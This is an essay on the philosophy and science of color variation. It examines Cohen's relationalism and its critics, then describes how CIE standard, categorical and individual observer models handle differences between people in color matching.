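Hansen objects that Wy and Zed also disagree about which of two things is *greener*, as they did about the lights of 500 and 510 nanometers. People can set different standards for "hot", but if one says that 40 degrees is hotter than 35 and the other denies it, they can't both be right unless one of them is using the words in an unusual way. Wy and Zed put the lights in a different order, so their disagreement isn't just about where "green" begins on a single scale.

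A defender of Gómez-Torrente could compare "greener" with "milder". If Wy's idea of mild weather is 15 degrees and Zed's is 20, they will disagree about whether a 15-degree day is milder than a 20-degree day. Each of them means "closer to my ideal", and how close a day comes to 15 or 20 degrees is objective. "Greener" could likewise mean "closer to what I call unique green".

Hansen replies with a case in which Wy and Zed agree that light of 516 nanometers is unique green, but Wy finds 510 greener than 522 and Zed finds the opposite. Both lights are six nanometers from 516, so "closer" can't mean closer in wavelength. The case is imaginary but quite plausible, given Emery and colleagues' evidence that the two sides of a hue vary independently.

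One could say that the two lights are equally green and that Wy and Zed are both mistaken. Hansen points out that this gives up the main attraction of Gómez-Torrente's account, that it didn't overrule any normal observer. One could also compare "greener" with "bigger". Kareem Abdul-Jabbar is taller than Hulk Hogan but weighs less, so two people can disagree about who is bigger because one cares more about height and the other about weight. Hansen answers that Gómez-Torrente treats hue as a single dimension, so observers have no separate dimensions to prioritize differently.

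But even a single dimension has two directions. For Wy, a step toward yellow might count as a bigger departure from green than an equal step toward blue, and for Zed the reverse might hold. Each would then have an objective scale of greenness, defined entirely in terms of wavelength, but we could find the right weights for Wy's scale only by asking how the lights look to Wy. Gómez-Torrente's view could perhaps be defended in this form, but it would be hard to distinguish in practice from the view that lights are greener *to* Wy or *to* Zed.

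Byrne and Hilbert can ignore this argument, because they never claimed that both observers were right. On their view, the greener of two lights is presumably the one with the larger proportion of G, and at most one observer can be right about which light that is.

### Who has to prove what?

Byrne and Hilbert think Cohen has the burden of proof. We ordinarily suppose that things simply have colors, that some colors exclude others, and that a thing can look a color it isn't. If we start from these assumptions, we need a reason to accept that Wy is right if and only if Zed is. Cohen thinks the burden has shifted because no one has found anything that favors one observer. He calls the belief in an unknown fact "unwarranted optimism".

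Each side seems to have to support its own conclusion. Even if nothing favors Zed over Wy, it doesn't follow that both are right. The ordinary view of color also gives Byrne and Hilbert an advantage on whether tomatoes are simply red. The advantage is much smaller on whether exactly one narrow range of surfaces is unique green, because most people have never thought about that question and those who try to find the range disagree about where it is.

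Their physicalism also gives them more to explain. Byrne notes that Cohen's argument applies equally to *primitivists*, who think that objects have colors but that colors are neither physical properties nor dispositions to affect perceivers. A primitivist can say that being unique green is just being unique green, without explaining it further. But someone who says that it is a type of reflectance has to choose among countless equally real types that differ only slightly. Byrne and Hilbert don't have to know which type it is, but they need some reason to think that one of them is the right one, and neither the Professor Plum example nor the row of chips provides one.

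The difficulty is that there may be no fact to know, not that the fact would be unknowable. According to Byrne and Hilbert, Cohen himself isn't convinced that unknowable color facts are objectionable. Human color experience might be consistent enough to pick out a broad type of reflectance as green, but not a single narrow type as unique green. The chip would then be green, with no fact about whether it had a trace of yellow. A physicalist could accept this and still hold that tomatoes are red whoever looks at them.

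## Cohen's answer that color is relative to perceiver and circumstance

Cohen thinks there are facts about whether the chip has a trace of yellow, but that these facts are relative to the observer. The chip has a trace of yellow for Wy and none for Zed. On his view, a thing can be red or unique green only *for S in C*, where S is a kind of visual system and C is a kind of viewing circumstance.

The comparison with poison shows why this is not a contradiction. If Brandy said of a bush "It's poisonous to me" and a deer could answer "It isn't poisonous to me", both would be right. They would contradict each other only if the bush were poisonous or not regardless of who ate it. Similarly, the chip can be unique green for Zed and slightly yellowish for Wy in the same light. These are different properties, and the chip has both. Zed's experience represents the first and Wy's represents the second,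 so both see the chip correctly.

In general, if a thing stands in a relation to one person, nothing follows about whether it stands in that relation to another. Cohen's example is that Aristotle taught Alexander, which leaves open whether he also taught Cleopatra. Some colors still exclude others; for example, the chip can't be both unique green and slightly yellowish for Zed in the same circumstance.

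Michael Tye thinks this is not enough. He says we know by reflection alone that nothing can be red and green all over, and that this doesn't depend on who is looking. Cohen, in *Redder and Realer*, answers that someone might say just as confidently that nothing can be moving and at rest at once. Yet a passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. So reflection can mislead us about whether a property is relative. That doesn't show it misleads us about color, and physicists had much better evidence about motion than anyone has about unique green.

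Cohen gives a fuller account in his book *The Red and the Real* (2009). Byrne and Hilbert report that he identifies being red for a perceiver S in a circumstance C with a functional role, that of making things look red to such a perceiver in such a circumstance. A functional role is a job that things of different kinds can do. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks, for example, are both clocks because they keep time. Likewise, two chips with different reflectances can both be unique green for Zed, because something about each surface makes it look unique green to Zed. This gives Cohen an advantage over Byrne and Hilbert, who can't say which reflectances make up unique green. Cohen can say that the ones that count for Zed are those that look unique green to Zed.

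Another relationalist, Brian McLaughlin, holds that redness for a kind of perceiver is the underlying property that makes things look red to perceivers of that kind, and that all such things must share it. In *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception*, Cohen objects that things which look red to us differ too much physically to share any such property, so on McLaughlin's account nothing would be red.

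Another objection is that colors don't look like relations. When you see a tomato, its redness seems to lie wholly on its surface, and McGinn pointed out that seeing something as red is not like seeing it as to the left of something else. Critics who say this usually make an exception for the back of a compact disc, whose colors change whenever you move your head. Cohen replies that we notice the relation there only because we can't help comparing one look with the next. The color of a tomato also varies with the perceiver and the circumstance, but noticing this takes more effort or a second person. He seems right that a single look can't settle the matter, just as feeling that a suitcase is heavy doesn't reveal that its weight depends on the planet.

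### Relativism and pluralism

*Relativism* about color is another way to let both observers be right. Relativists keep a single property, unique green, and say that the truth about which things have it varies with the perceiver. Andy Egan developed this view without committing himself to it, and Berit Brogaard defends it. "The chip is unique green" is then true relative to Zed and false relative to Wy. Cohen compares this to people who each believe that their own pants are on fire. In one sense they all believe the same thing, but it may be true of one of them and false of the rest. Relativism preserves the impression that Wy and Zed contradict each other, since each can truly say that the other is wrong. But Byrne and Hilbert point out that Zed's perception is then correct relative to Zed and incorrect relative to Wy, so a relativist who wants both observers to be right must explain why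 each should be judged by their own standard. Cohen objects that relativists don't explain why the truth about every color should depend on the same things, such as the perceiver's cones and the viewing distance. We would expect this if colors are relations to perceivers.

*Pluralists* such as Mark Kalderon and Vivian Mizrahi say that the chip has many colors, none of which is a relation to perceivers. Wy's visual system responds to one of these colors and Zed's to another, much as two radios in the same room can pick up different stations. Cohen objects with an imaginary pair, Maxwell and Twin Maxwell. Their visual systems respond to the same physical property of an object, but their brains process the signals so differently that it looks pure blue to one and orange to the other. Since they are detecting the same property, they can't be detecting two different colors. Adam Pautz, who reviewed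 Cohen's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that a pluralist can say Twin Maxwell is wrong, but he sees a problem with this answer. If all fruit and leaves had been similar shades of dull brown before any animal could see color, animals would still have evolved to see them in bright, contrasting colors, because this would help them find food. So if our brains partly determine which colors we see, it would be luck if we ever saw the true ones. This is a problem for the pluralist's answer to an invented case. Pluralism may do as well as relationalism for Wy and Zed, because the surfaces that look unique green to Zed are not quite the same ones that look unique green to Wy.

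### Fine-grained and coarse-grained colors

S has to specify both Zed and the exact state of Zed's visual system at the time, including the pigments in Zed's eyes and what those eyes have adapted to. If Zed stares at a red wall for a minute and then looks back at the chip, the chip will look different, and Cohen has no more reason to call one of these looks mistaken than to call Wy mistaken. C has to specify the light, the background, the distance and the angle. Colors relative to such exact states and circumstances are *fine-grained colors*, and Cohen thinks the visual system represents these.

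Colors relative to a single perceiver and circumstance can't be what we talk about. Nobody who calls a lemon yellow means to describe the state of their own retinas, and people with different retinas can agree that it is yellow. Cohen therefore adds *coarse-grained colors*, which are relative to broader kinds of perceivers and circumstances, and the conversation determines which kinds. When you say that a tomato is red, you normally mean that it is red for people with vision like ours in the sort of light we usually have. You would say so if you were talking about bees or candlelight.

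Other words depend on context in this way. In *Redness, Reality, and Relationalism*, Cohen discusses a ferry sign telling drivers that cars must not move while the ferry is in motion. Everyone understands "move" as relative to the deck and "in motion" as relative to the sea or the land.

Keith Allen, who took the ferry example from Frank Jackson, doubts that color words behave like this. Suppose Jack and Jill each see a bucket and a spade as matching in color, but Jack calls that color blue and Jill calls it blue-green. It would be very odd to say "The bucket is blue, but the spade is blue-green" to mean that the bucket is blue for Jack and the spade is blue-green for Jill. Yet we can naturally say that something is a small elephant but not a small animal, even though the standard for "small" changes partway through the sentence.

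Cohen doesn't think such tests are decisive, but he concedes that his account may not describe what people now mean by color words, and he offers it as a revision. People talked about motion long before anyone discovered that it is relative to a frame of reference. It seems better to interpret their words so that much of what they said was true than to call all of it false or incomplete. This is a reasonable way to treat old words after a discovery, but, as Cohen accepts, it means that ordinary usage is no evidence for relationalism.

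Surveys do not settle what people think either. Cohen and Nichols described a case of variation to undergraduates, some of whom answered that there was no absolute fact about who was right. Pautz points out that someone who thinks nothing is colored could give the same answer. Roberts and colleagues found that ordinary people tend not to be relationalists.

A tomato in a dim room can be dark gray for you at this moment and also be red in the coarse-grained sense, so a coarse-grained color isn't just a broader version of a fine-grained one, in the way that red is a broader version of scarlet. Cohen also doesn't think that the perceivers who matter in a conversation are the only ones who see colors as they really are. Similarly, if we agreed for some purpose to count a man as bald when he has fewer than a hundred hairs, we would not have discovered where baldness begins.

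Coarse-grained colors let Cohen explain how people can disagree about color. Suppose someone whose eyes are in an unusual condition says that a ripe lemon is green, and you say it is yellow. On Cohen's account, your visual systems represent two different fine-grained colors, and the lemon has both, so your perceptions don't conflict. But what you each think and say is about how the lemon looks to people with ordinary vision, so you do disagree, and you are right.

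### Three ways to be wrong

Cohen describes three kinds of error in color perception, in response to the worry that relationalists count so many perceptions as correct that none could be wrong. Ruling out error would be a serious fault, because we often correct ourselves and one another about color, and many philosophers think that an experience represents something only if it could misrepresent it.

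The simplest case is hallucination. If a drunk man sees a pink elephant in an empty room, there is no elephant to be pink for him or anyone else. Cohen admits that this error has little to do with color.

The second kind involves an abnormal cause. Cohen imagines a ripe tomato with telekinetic powers that acts on the visual part of his brain, without affecting his eyes, and makes him see it as green. A blow to the head would be a more realistic example. Cohen prefers to say that a visual experience is mistaken if it doesn't come about in roughly the way that visual experiences normally do, though one could say instead that the tomato really is green for him in this strange circumstance. He grants that there may be no sharp line between normal and abnormal causes.

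The most important kind of error comes from a false belief about one's circumstances. Cohen once parked a red rental car in daylight, and when he returned after dark he walked past it repeatedly because the parking lot's sodium lamps made it look gray. The car was gray for him in that light, so his visual system was right. But he took it to be gray in the ordinary sense, meaning gray for people like him in the circumstances they usually encounter, and that was false. The mistake can also come from a change in the perceiver. An experimenter might secretly put something that alters color vision in a subject's coffee, and she would go on describing colors as though her vision were normal.

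Cohen's answer also covers some familiar illusions. The Benham disk has a black and white pattern, but pale colored rings appear on it when it spins six to eight times a second. One of the rings may be blue for you while the disk spins. You are wrong only if you conclude that the disk is blue for people like you in ordinary circumstances.

It sounds strange to say that in all these cases the person sees correctly and makes the mistake afterward. Cohen replies that we can be sure people make mistakes about color without being sure which part of the mind is responsible. He compares this to a grammatical sentence that sounds wrong because it is too complicated to keep in mind. He also finds some errors in vision itself. *Redder and Realer* says that when two squares that reflect light alike look different because of their surroundings, the visual system represents them as squares that would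 still look different in the same surroundings. That is false, and we could check it by moving one square next to the other.

Errors that depend on beliefs are harder to attribute to babies and animals. Byrne and Hilbert describe a macaque that has learned to press a yellow button for food. It seems to know something about the button, but it probably has no thoughts about normal perceivers. Cohen accepts that such creatures make assumptions about normal perceivers without being aware of them, and compares them to babies, who seem to assume that objects move along continuous paths. The comparison helps only a little, since an assumption about how objects move seems much simpler than one about which perceivers are like oneself.

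### Do fine-grained colors do anything?

Byrne and Hilbert object that, on Cohen's view, we almost never see the same fine-grained color twice. Suppose you are looking at a bowl of oranges and bananas and someone replaces a banana with an orange. The surroundings of every other piece of fruit have changed, so Cohen's view implies that you now see each of them as having a new fine-grained color, even if none of them looks any different. The same would follow if you looked at a white wall for a few seconds and then back at the bowl.

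Properties like these seem useless. You can learn that the tastiest tomatoes of a certain variety are striped and slightly yellowish green, but you could learn this from fine-grained colors only if you always viewed the tomatoes against the same background, in the same light and with your eyes in the same state. Fine-grained colors don't explain what people do in matching experiments either, because they match colors by how they look in the ordinary sense. Byrne and Hilbert ask why we would have evolved to see such colors.

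Cohen agrees that fine-grained colors may have little biological importance on their own. His best reply is that coarse-grained colors can be useful to animals. Ripe fruits with different fine-grained colors may all be crimson for the relevant perceivers in the relevant circumstances, and this is what an animal needs to know. He also explains how we can see that two things match even when we see no fine-grained color that they share. If part of a white coffee cup is in sunlight and the rest is in shadow, the two parts look different in one way, but we can also see that they would match if both were in the sun.

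This answers the objection about usefulness fairly well. But Byrne and Hilbert also doubt that vision can detect fine-grained colors at all, since these depend on so many features of the perceiver and the scene. Cohen replies that he includes a feature only if there is evidence that the visual system is sensitive to it. This doesn't seem to be enough. A spring scale is sensitive to altitude, because it reads slightly lower on a mountain, where gravity is weaker, but it doesn't measure altitude. Similarly, the density of Zed's lens could affect how the chip looks to Zed without Zed's visual system representing anything about the lens.

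Cohen takes a more modest position in *Redness, Reality, and Relationalism*, where he accepts that a perceiver gains nothing by representing colors as relations to itself, because it always sees with the same visual system. Theorists describe experience this way, he says, to avoid treating most perceptions as mistaken. This position is easier to defend, but it makes fine-grained colors seem less like something we see and more like part of a theory of why both observers are right.

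Even then, the two observers may not both be right. Suppose the part of Zed's visual system that registers the lighting makes a small error. Zed would then see the chip as unique green for someone in a slightly different light, and it might not be. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that relationalists can't guarantee that both observers are right. But Cohen can accept that visual systems sometimes make mistakes. He needs only to deny that one of two normal observers must be wrong whenever the chip looks different to them.

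### Can both speakers be right?

Suppose Zed says "The chip is unique green" and Wy answers "No, it's slightly yellowish". Cohen takes color words in ordinary conversation to be about normal perceivers in normal circumstances. But normal perceivers differ too much for the chip to be either unique green or slightly yellowish for them in general, so both statements are false. Byrne and Hilbert make the same point about a man who says that a lemon is unique yellow. This result is awkward for a theory whose main attraction was that nobody had to be wrong, and dispositionalists have the same difficulty with unique green.

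Cohen could say that the relevant perceivers are different in a conversation like this one. Pautz takes him to say that each statement concerns only the speaker who makes it. Zed's statement is then about Zed's visual system and Wy's is about Wy's, so both are true, but they no longer conflict. Pautz imagines that one observer calls a chip pure green and leaves, and another then says it isn't pure green. It seems obvious that the second speaker is contradicting the first. He thinks the contradiction is much less obvious when a ten-year-old says that knock-knock jokes are funny and a comedian says they aren't.

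The results depend on who counts as relevant:

| Relevant perceivers | Zed: "It is unique green" | Wy: "It is slightly yellowish" | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal observers in general | False | False | Yes |
| Each speaker alone | True | True | No |
| People who see as Zed does | True | False | Yes |

Cohen admits that this is a hard case. He says that when only one person with normal vision is speaking, we try to interpret their words as true. When two such people seem to contradict each other, we can't easily do this for both, and it isn't obvious what listeners do or should do. He takes this to show only that it can be hard to tell which standard applies in a conversation. Byrne and Hilbert answer that someone could truly say, in an ordinary conversation, that the chip looks unique green to Zed but isn't, so we would have no reason to reinterpret the words.

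Cohen's reply doesn't remove the difficulty. No choice of perceivers makes the two statements both true and conflicting. He can still say that Wy and Zed both *see* the chip correctly, because that claim concerns fine-grained colors. If that is all he claims, then his view is about visual systems, and Wy and Zed may both be wrong when they say what color the chip is.

### What it is to look red

Byrne and Hilbert's last objection is that Cohen never explains the most important phrase in his theory. If we put his explanations together, we get three steps:

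1. A thing is red for S in C if it is disposed to look red to S in C.
2. It looks red to S if it causes S, who is attending to it, to have an experience of red.
3. An experience of red is the kind of mental state that people are typically in when they attend to red things.

The third step mentions red things, which we wanted to understand. Byrne and Hilbert suspect that "red for S in C" may not stand for anything. Cohen says no more, because he wants his theory to be compatible with every major view of what color experience is.

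In *Redder and Realer*, Cohen answers Tye's regress argument against relationalism, which resembles the one Boghossian and Velleman raised against dispositionalism. He replies that we can't replace one description with another inside a statement about how things look, even when both describe the same property. For example, a floor can look wet without looking covered in H2O. Byrne and Hilbert gave much the same reply on the dispositionalist's behalf.

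Pautz has a version of the objection that this reply doesn't answer. Many philosophers think that experiencing a certain shade of red *is* representing something as that shade. If the shade is the property of causing that experience, then it is the property of causing someone to represent that very property. Cohen's point about descriptions doesn't apply here, because this is a claim about causes, not about how anything looks. Cohen therefore needs some other account of the experience.

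Cohen might say that an experience of red is a type of brain state. Pautz objects that an experience of a red, round thing is by its nature an experience of something red and round, while a brain state, like a printed sentence, is about something only because of how it is connected to the world. Not everyone would accept this objection. But if Cohen avoids it by leaving open what an experience of red is, he has not explained "red for Zed" the way "eating it makes Brandy sick" explains "poisonous to Brandy".

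Experiments on unique hues help somewhat. Without a theory of experience, we can identify the lights that are unique green for Zed by finding where Zed answers "too blue" and "too yellow" equally often. But Zed has to understand "blue" and "yellow" to take part, so this procedure tests for the relation without defining it.

### Roberts's objection

Roberts, in *Color relationalism, ordinary illusion, and color incompatibility*, argues that Cohen's account of ordinary error conflicts with his reason for being a relationalist. Cohen's variation argument depends on the premise that nothing makes one observer's perception correct at the expense of another's. But suppose an experimenter lights an unripe tomato so that it looks red to Sally, who doesn't know that anything is unusual. On Cohen's account, she is wrong to think it is red, and someone who saw it in daylight and thought it was green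 would be right. The tomato's coarse-grained color makes one of them right and the other wrong. Because people usually assume that they and their circumstances are normal, they must be thinking about coarse-grained colors most of the time. So, contrary to Cohen's premise, there is often something that makes one person right and another wrong.

If we also *perceive* coarse-grained colors, Roberts says, the premise is false. Cohen sometimes writes as though we do. He calls a case like Sally's a perceptual illusion and defines an illusion as an error in what someone perceptually represents. But elsewhere he says that we represent coarse-grained colors only in thought and speech. Roberts replies that the same problem then arises for thoughts. Cohen says it is hard to imagine what could make Zed's perception correct and Wy's incorrect. Yet he can easily imagine that one thought about a thing's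 color is correct and another incorrect because the thing has the first color and lacks the second. Byrne and Hilbert say the same about perceptions, so Cohen should be able to imagine it there too.

The objection is strongest where the circumstances vary. Cohen uses the identical strips on different backgrounds to argue that no circumstance reveals a thing's true color, and then says that Sally is wrong because her circumstances are unusual. He can reply that what counts as unusual depends only on our interests, like the agreed cutoff for how few hairs make someone bald. Sally is wrong by the standard we use, but nothing about the tomato makes that standard the correct one. This reply seems consistent, though it makes ordinary mistakes about color depend on our interests more than most people would expect.

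The objection is weaker against Cohen's claim about Wy and Zed. We can say what makes Sally wrong without first deciding what color the tomato really is, because it would look green to her and to nearly everyone else in daylight. No similar fact makes Wy or Zed wrong, since both are normal observers in the same light, and other normal observers disagree about the chip as much as they do. One can therefore accept a standard for Sally and still doubt that there is one for them. But Roberts does show that Cohen can't defend his premise by saying that it is hard to imagine how one representation of a color could be right and another wrong.

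### Choosing S and C

We can't say whether the chip is "unique green for S in C" until someone specifies S and C. The choice also determines what counts as a mistake. If S is Zed's visual system at this moment and C is this window in this light, Zed can be wrong only in unusual ways, for example by hallucinating. Neither what he saw yesterday nor what Wy says would count against his judgment. If S is normal observers in general and C is daylight, many mistakes are possible, but no chip is unique green.

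There are useful choices in between. Suppose S is Zed as Zed usually is, and C is ordinary daylight. Zed can then be wrong about the chip this afternoon, perhaps after staring at a red wall, and we could find out by asking Zed again on several other days. Wy could be right about what is unique green for Zed, if Wy had seen the results and Zed had forgotten them. Zed then has a standard to meet that doesn't depend on Wy's eyes. But no fact about the chip requires this choice, and we would have to defend it by saying what we wanted to know.

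Saying that the long reply about necklaces is good *for* one of the two users leaves the same details unspecified. We would have to decide whether this means the user in a hurry today or the user on most days, and what would show that the user had given the reply the wrong score.

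## Standard, categorical and individual observers in color measurement

People who make and sell colored goods also have to specify an observer and viewing conditions. They have had a standard way to do this since 1931, when the International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) adopted one imaginary observer for everyone to use. Color scientists have since added observers for larger patches of color, different ages, a few types of people, and individuals. They have had to decide when a shared standard is good enough and when it is worth finding out how a particular person sees.

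### Seventeen pairs of eyes

The standard observer is based on two experiments from the late 1920s, one by W. D. Wright at Imperial College in London and the other by J. Guild at the National Physical Laboratory. Wright's observers looked at a small square with light of a single wavelength in one half and a mixture of red, green and blue lights, called *primaries*, in the other. Wright recorded how much of each primary it took to make the halves match. Some single-wavelength lights are too vivid for any mixture to match, so he added a little of one primary to the single-wavelength side and counted it as a negative amount.

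Wright tested ten people and Guild seven. Broadbent, in *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*, retraces how their results became a table. When Wright's observers matched a standard white light, the share of red in the mixture ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the share of green from 0.32 to 0.54, because some people have more yellow pigment than others over the center of the retina. Wright settled on averages of 0.243 and 0.410, using a graphical method whose precision Broadbent doubts.

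Guild measured matches at only 36 wavelengths and filled in the others from a graph. Wright published his results in terms of the laboratory's three standard primaries. Guild converted his own results to the same primaries, saw that the two sets were almost identical, and averaged them. If he gave the two sets equal weight, as seems likely, each of his seven observers counted for more than each of Wright's ten. In a 1932 paper, Guild and T. Smith mentioned smoothing the averages and correcting an error in one of Wright's figures, but they didn't identify the error or publish the smoothed table. Broadbent had to work backward from the final standard to reconstruct it. He assumes they were in a hurry to finish before the CIE met in 1931.

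The standard observer can still be a good standard. Two independent experiments gave nearly the same average, which is good evidence that the average is about right, but not that any particular person is close to it. Webster (2015) points out in *Individual Differences in Color Vision* that the standard observer doesn't necessarily describe any real person's color vision and may be a poor approximation for many.

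### From a table to three numbers

The standard observer consists of three *color-matching functions*, x̄, ȳ and z̄, each of which has a value for every wavelength. The CIE derived them from the averaged red, green and blue amounts in a way that removed the negative numbers. Anyone can use them to calculate three *tristimulus values*, X, Y and Z, for a surface under a given light. The formula for Z is

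Z = k Σ E(λ) R(λ) z̄(λ)

Here E(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ, R(λ) is the surface's reflectance, and k is a scaling constant. To get Z, one multiplies E(λ), R(λ) and z̄(λ) at each wavelength, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by k. X and Y come from the same formula, with x̄ or ȳ in place of z̄.

A real calculation covers the whole visible spectrum in small steps. With only three wavelengths, k set to 1 and simplified numbers, it might look like this for a green chip:

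| Wavelength (nm) | Light | Reflectance | z̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 480 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 520 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 5 |

The total is 34, so Z = 34. Another surface with the same X, Y and Z should match this one. The CIE adds that the viewing conditions must be the same and the color-matching functions must apply to the person looking.

Tristimulus values predict which things match, but not how they look. A patch that looks brown among other colors can look orange through a narrow tube, although the light from the patch, and so its X, Y and Z, hasn't changed. So even values calculated with Zed's own color-matching functions would only improve our predictions of which chips Zed can tell apart, not of which one looks unique green to Zed.

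Byrne and Hilbert think color measurement is mostly about *physical color*, the optical properties that make things look colored. They say that rubies would have had their type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved, and the same reasoning applies to tristimulus values. The standard observer's table came from 17 people, but now that it is fixed, a ruby's values depend only on the ruby and the light. Similarly, some mountains were 10,000 feet high before anyone defined the foot. So a measurement can involve human observers and still describe something that an object has when nobody is around. However, the ruby also has values calculated with Wy's color-matching functions and others calculated with Zed's. These are just as objective, and nothing about the ruby determines which set we should use.

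### When a match fails

Two lights can match for the standard observer but not for a real person, which color scientists call *observer metamerism*. Suppose a display whose blue primary emits only at 440 nanometers has to reproduce the green chip. To match the chip's Z of 34 for the standard observer, it needs 20 units of this light, since 20 × 1.7 = 34. Now suppose Wy's lens is denser than average, so that the three values of z̄ for Wy are 1.4, 0.7 and 0.1. For Wy, the chip's Z is 14 + 10.5 + 5 = 29.5 but the display's is only 20 × 1.4 = 28, so the display looks less blue to Wy than the chip does.

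A broader primary would do better. If it emits 12 units at 440 nanometers and 17 at 480, the total for the standard observer is again 34, but for Wy it is now 28.7, which is closer to 29.5. The result no longer depends on the observer's sensitivity at a single wavelength, because a broad primary averages over several, as the light from most surfaces does.

Manufacturers use narrow primaries because they allow more vivid colors. Long and Fairchild, in *Reducing observer metamerism in wide-gamut multiprimary displays*, note that a standard for ultra-high-definition television calls for primaries as pure as light of a single wavelength. Such a display can cover about 67 percent of the usual diagram of visible colors by area, compared with 48 percent for the range used in digital cinema. But narrow primaries also make people disagree more about the colors on the screen. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024)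 simulated ten types of observer looking at an old cathode-ray monitor, a modern professional monitor and a laser display. Errors for observers who differed from the standard grew as the primaries became narrower.

Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026), in *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics*, calculated how large these errors are for people in earlier color-matching studies. They compared a good liquid-crystal monitor with an instrument that combines up to four very narrow bands of laser light, at wavelengths the experimenter can choose. The table gives the average error and, after the slash, the error for the worst-affected person. One unit is roughly the smallest difference people can see.

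| Color | Monitor | Narrow bands chosen for fine adjustment | Narrow bands chosen for agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 2.4 / 6.9 | 3.1 / 9.6 | 1.1 / 2.9 |
| Yellow | 1.2 / 4.6 | 4.0 / 12.4 | 0.6 / 1.9 |
| Green | 2.5 / 7.3 | 4.9 / 14.4 | 1.9 / 7.3 |
| Blue | 2.5 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 9.6 | 1.3 / 4.6 |
| Red | 1.4 / 4.6 | 1.9 / 6.7 | 1.2 / 4.5 |

All three ways of producing the colors were accurate to within a tenth of a unit for the standard observer, so someone who checked only against that observer would have no reason to prefer one. But for the average person, one set of bands produced a color almost five units away from the intended green.

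The results in the last column are encouraging because achieving them didn't require knowing who was looking. Korchagin and colleagues chose the wavelengths that gave the smallest average error for 75 people, then the intensities that gave the smallest error for the person worst affected. They calculated the figures in the table for 76 other people, so the choice wasn't simply tailored to the people it was tested on. For yellow, adjusting the intensities reduced the worst error from 3.5 units to 1.9 and the average from 0.9 to 0.6, so the standard didn't have to sacrifice unusual people to the average.

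These results are calculations that nobody has yet checked by asking people what they see. The real errors may well be larger, because the model leaves out some of the variation between people and the five colors are not very vivid. Korchagin and colleagues cite an experiment by Ko and colleagues in which whites that people had matched by eye on a liquid-crystal display and a laser projector differed by as much as 18.5 units. Fairchild and Heckaman, in *Metameric Observers*, simulated a large population and found that two objects that match for one observer can differ enough for another to give them different color names.

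### Adding age and field size

The 1931 observer is intended for small patches of color. BSI, the British standards body, gives the range as about 1 to 4 degrees of the visual field, and a circle 18 millimeters wide seen from half a meter takes up about 2 degrees. Larger patches also fall on parts of the retina with less yellow pigment, so in 1964 the CIE added a second standard observer for them. Industry has had both observers for decades, and people choose between them by the size of the patch.

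In 2006 the CIE published a model that calculates average color-matching functions for a given age and field size. It divides the density of the lens into a fixed part and a part that grows with age. Asano and colleagues give the formulas, which multiply the growing part by 1 at age 32, by 1.56 at 60 and by about 2.2 at 70. The peak density of the yellow pigment falls from about 0.35 for a 2-degree patch to about 0.10 for a 10-degree patch.

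This refinement is easy to make, since one only has to ask people their age. But age explains only about half of the variance in lens density. Even a perfect correction for age would reduce the standard deviation by less than 30 percent, and it would not correct for differences in the yellow pigment or the cones between people of the same age. Asano, Fairchild and Blondé found in *Observer variability experiment using a four-primary display and its relationship* that people varied much more than the 2006 model predicts.

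In 1989 the CIE also proposed a "standard deviate observer" for estimating how badly a color match might fail when the observer changes. Several researchers later reported that it greatly underestimated how much real people differ.

### Seven types of observer, or ten

People can also be sorted into a few types. Sarkar, Blondé and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Reducing Observer Metamerism in Industrial Applications*, started with color-matching data from 47 people and 61 sets of functions that the CIE's 2006 model gives for ages 20 to 80. They picked five representative sensitivities for each of the three kinds of cone, which made 125 combinations, and narrowed these down to seven observers.

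They then asked 30 people to compare colors on two displays, one with broad primaries and one with narrow ones. Each of 15 colors appeared in eight versions, one for each of the seven types and one for the CIE's standard observer for large patches. For most people, only one or two of the types gave an acceptable match for every color. Nobody favored the standard observer, and six people rejected its matches for more than half of the colors. If people had chosen among the eight versions at random, there would have been about a 2 percent chance that none of the 30 favored the standard.

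This is fairly good evidence that a few types can do better than one standard, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. Someone who tries seven types and keeps the best will get a good result partly by luck. The fair test is whether the same type also works for that person on other colors and displays. Because the evidence consists of preferences, we also can't convert it into the units Korchagin and colleagues use.

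Assigning someone to a type in this way takes 120 comparisons and two suitable displays. Far fewer comparisons might be enough. Korchagin and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, searching for pairs of lights that match for the standard observer but look as different as possible to real people. A person's answers to a few such pairs should reveal more than answers to many pairs that nearly everybody sees alike.

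Yuta Asano and Mark Fairchild later proposed ten observer types, which *ColorVideoVDP* used in its simulation. Film production is an obvious application, because people who work on the same film often see it on different displays. *Using Categorical Observers to Minimize Metameric Failures on Wide Color Gamut* (2024) describes an experiment that used two displays with very different primaries to test whether one of the ten types suits a given person best.

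Neither set of types has to match natural kinds of eye. The L pigment has two common versions, but Asano and colleagues report that some studies found separate groups of people in matching data and others found little or no sign of them. Other genetic differences probably blur the boundary between groups. If the variation is mostly continuous, any number of types is a compromise, and the right number depends on how large a mismatch people will accept.

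### A profile for one person

Asano and colleagues extended the CIE's 2006 model to individuals by adding eight numbers for how far someone departs from the average for their age. If all eight are zero, the result is the CIE's average observer. To estimate how much people vary, they combined earlier measurements of each quantity. This overestimated the differences in color matches, perhaps because the measurements included instrument errors and inconsistency within individuals. They therefore halved the variation in the cone pigments to fit the matches of 75 people. In the final model, the standard deviation is 18.7 percent for lens density, 36.5 percent for the yellow pigment, and between 1.3 and 2 nanometers for the peak sensitivities of the cones.

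The model can generate thousands of imaginary people, so a manufacturer can estimate how far a color might be from what customers expect without testing them. Asano and colleagues compared the predicted spread with the spread in three sets of real matches. The prediction was 5 percent too small for one set and 15 and 22 percent too large for the others. This seems good enough for most practical purposes, though in statistical tests on two of the sets, the predicted and real variances differed for most of the quantities measured.

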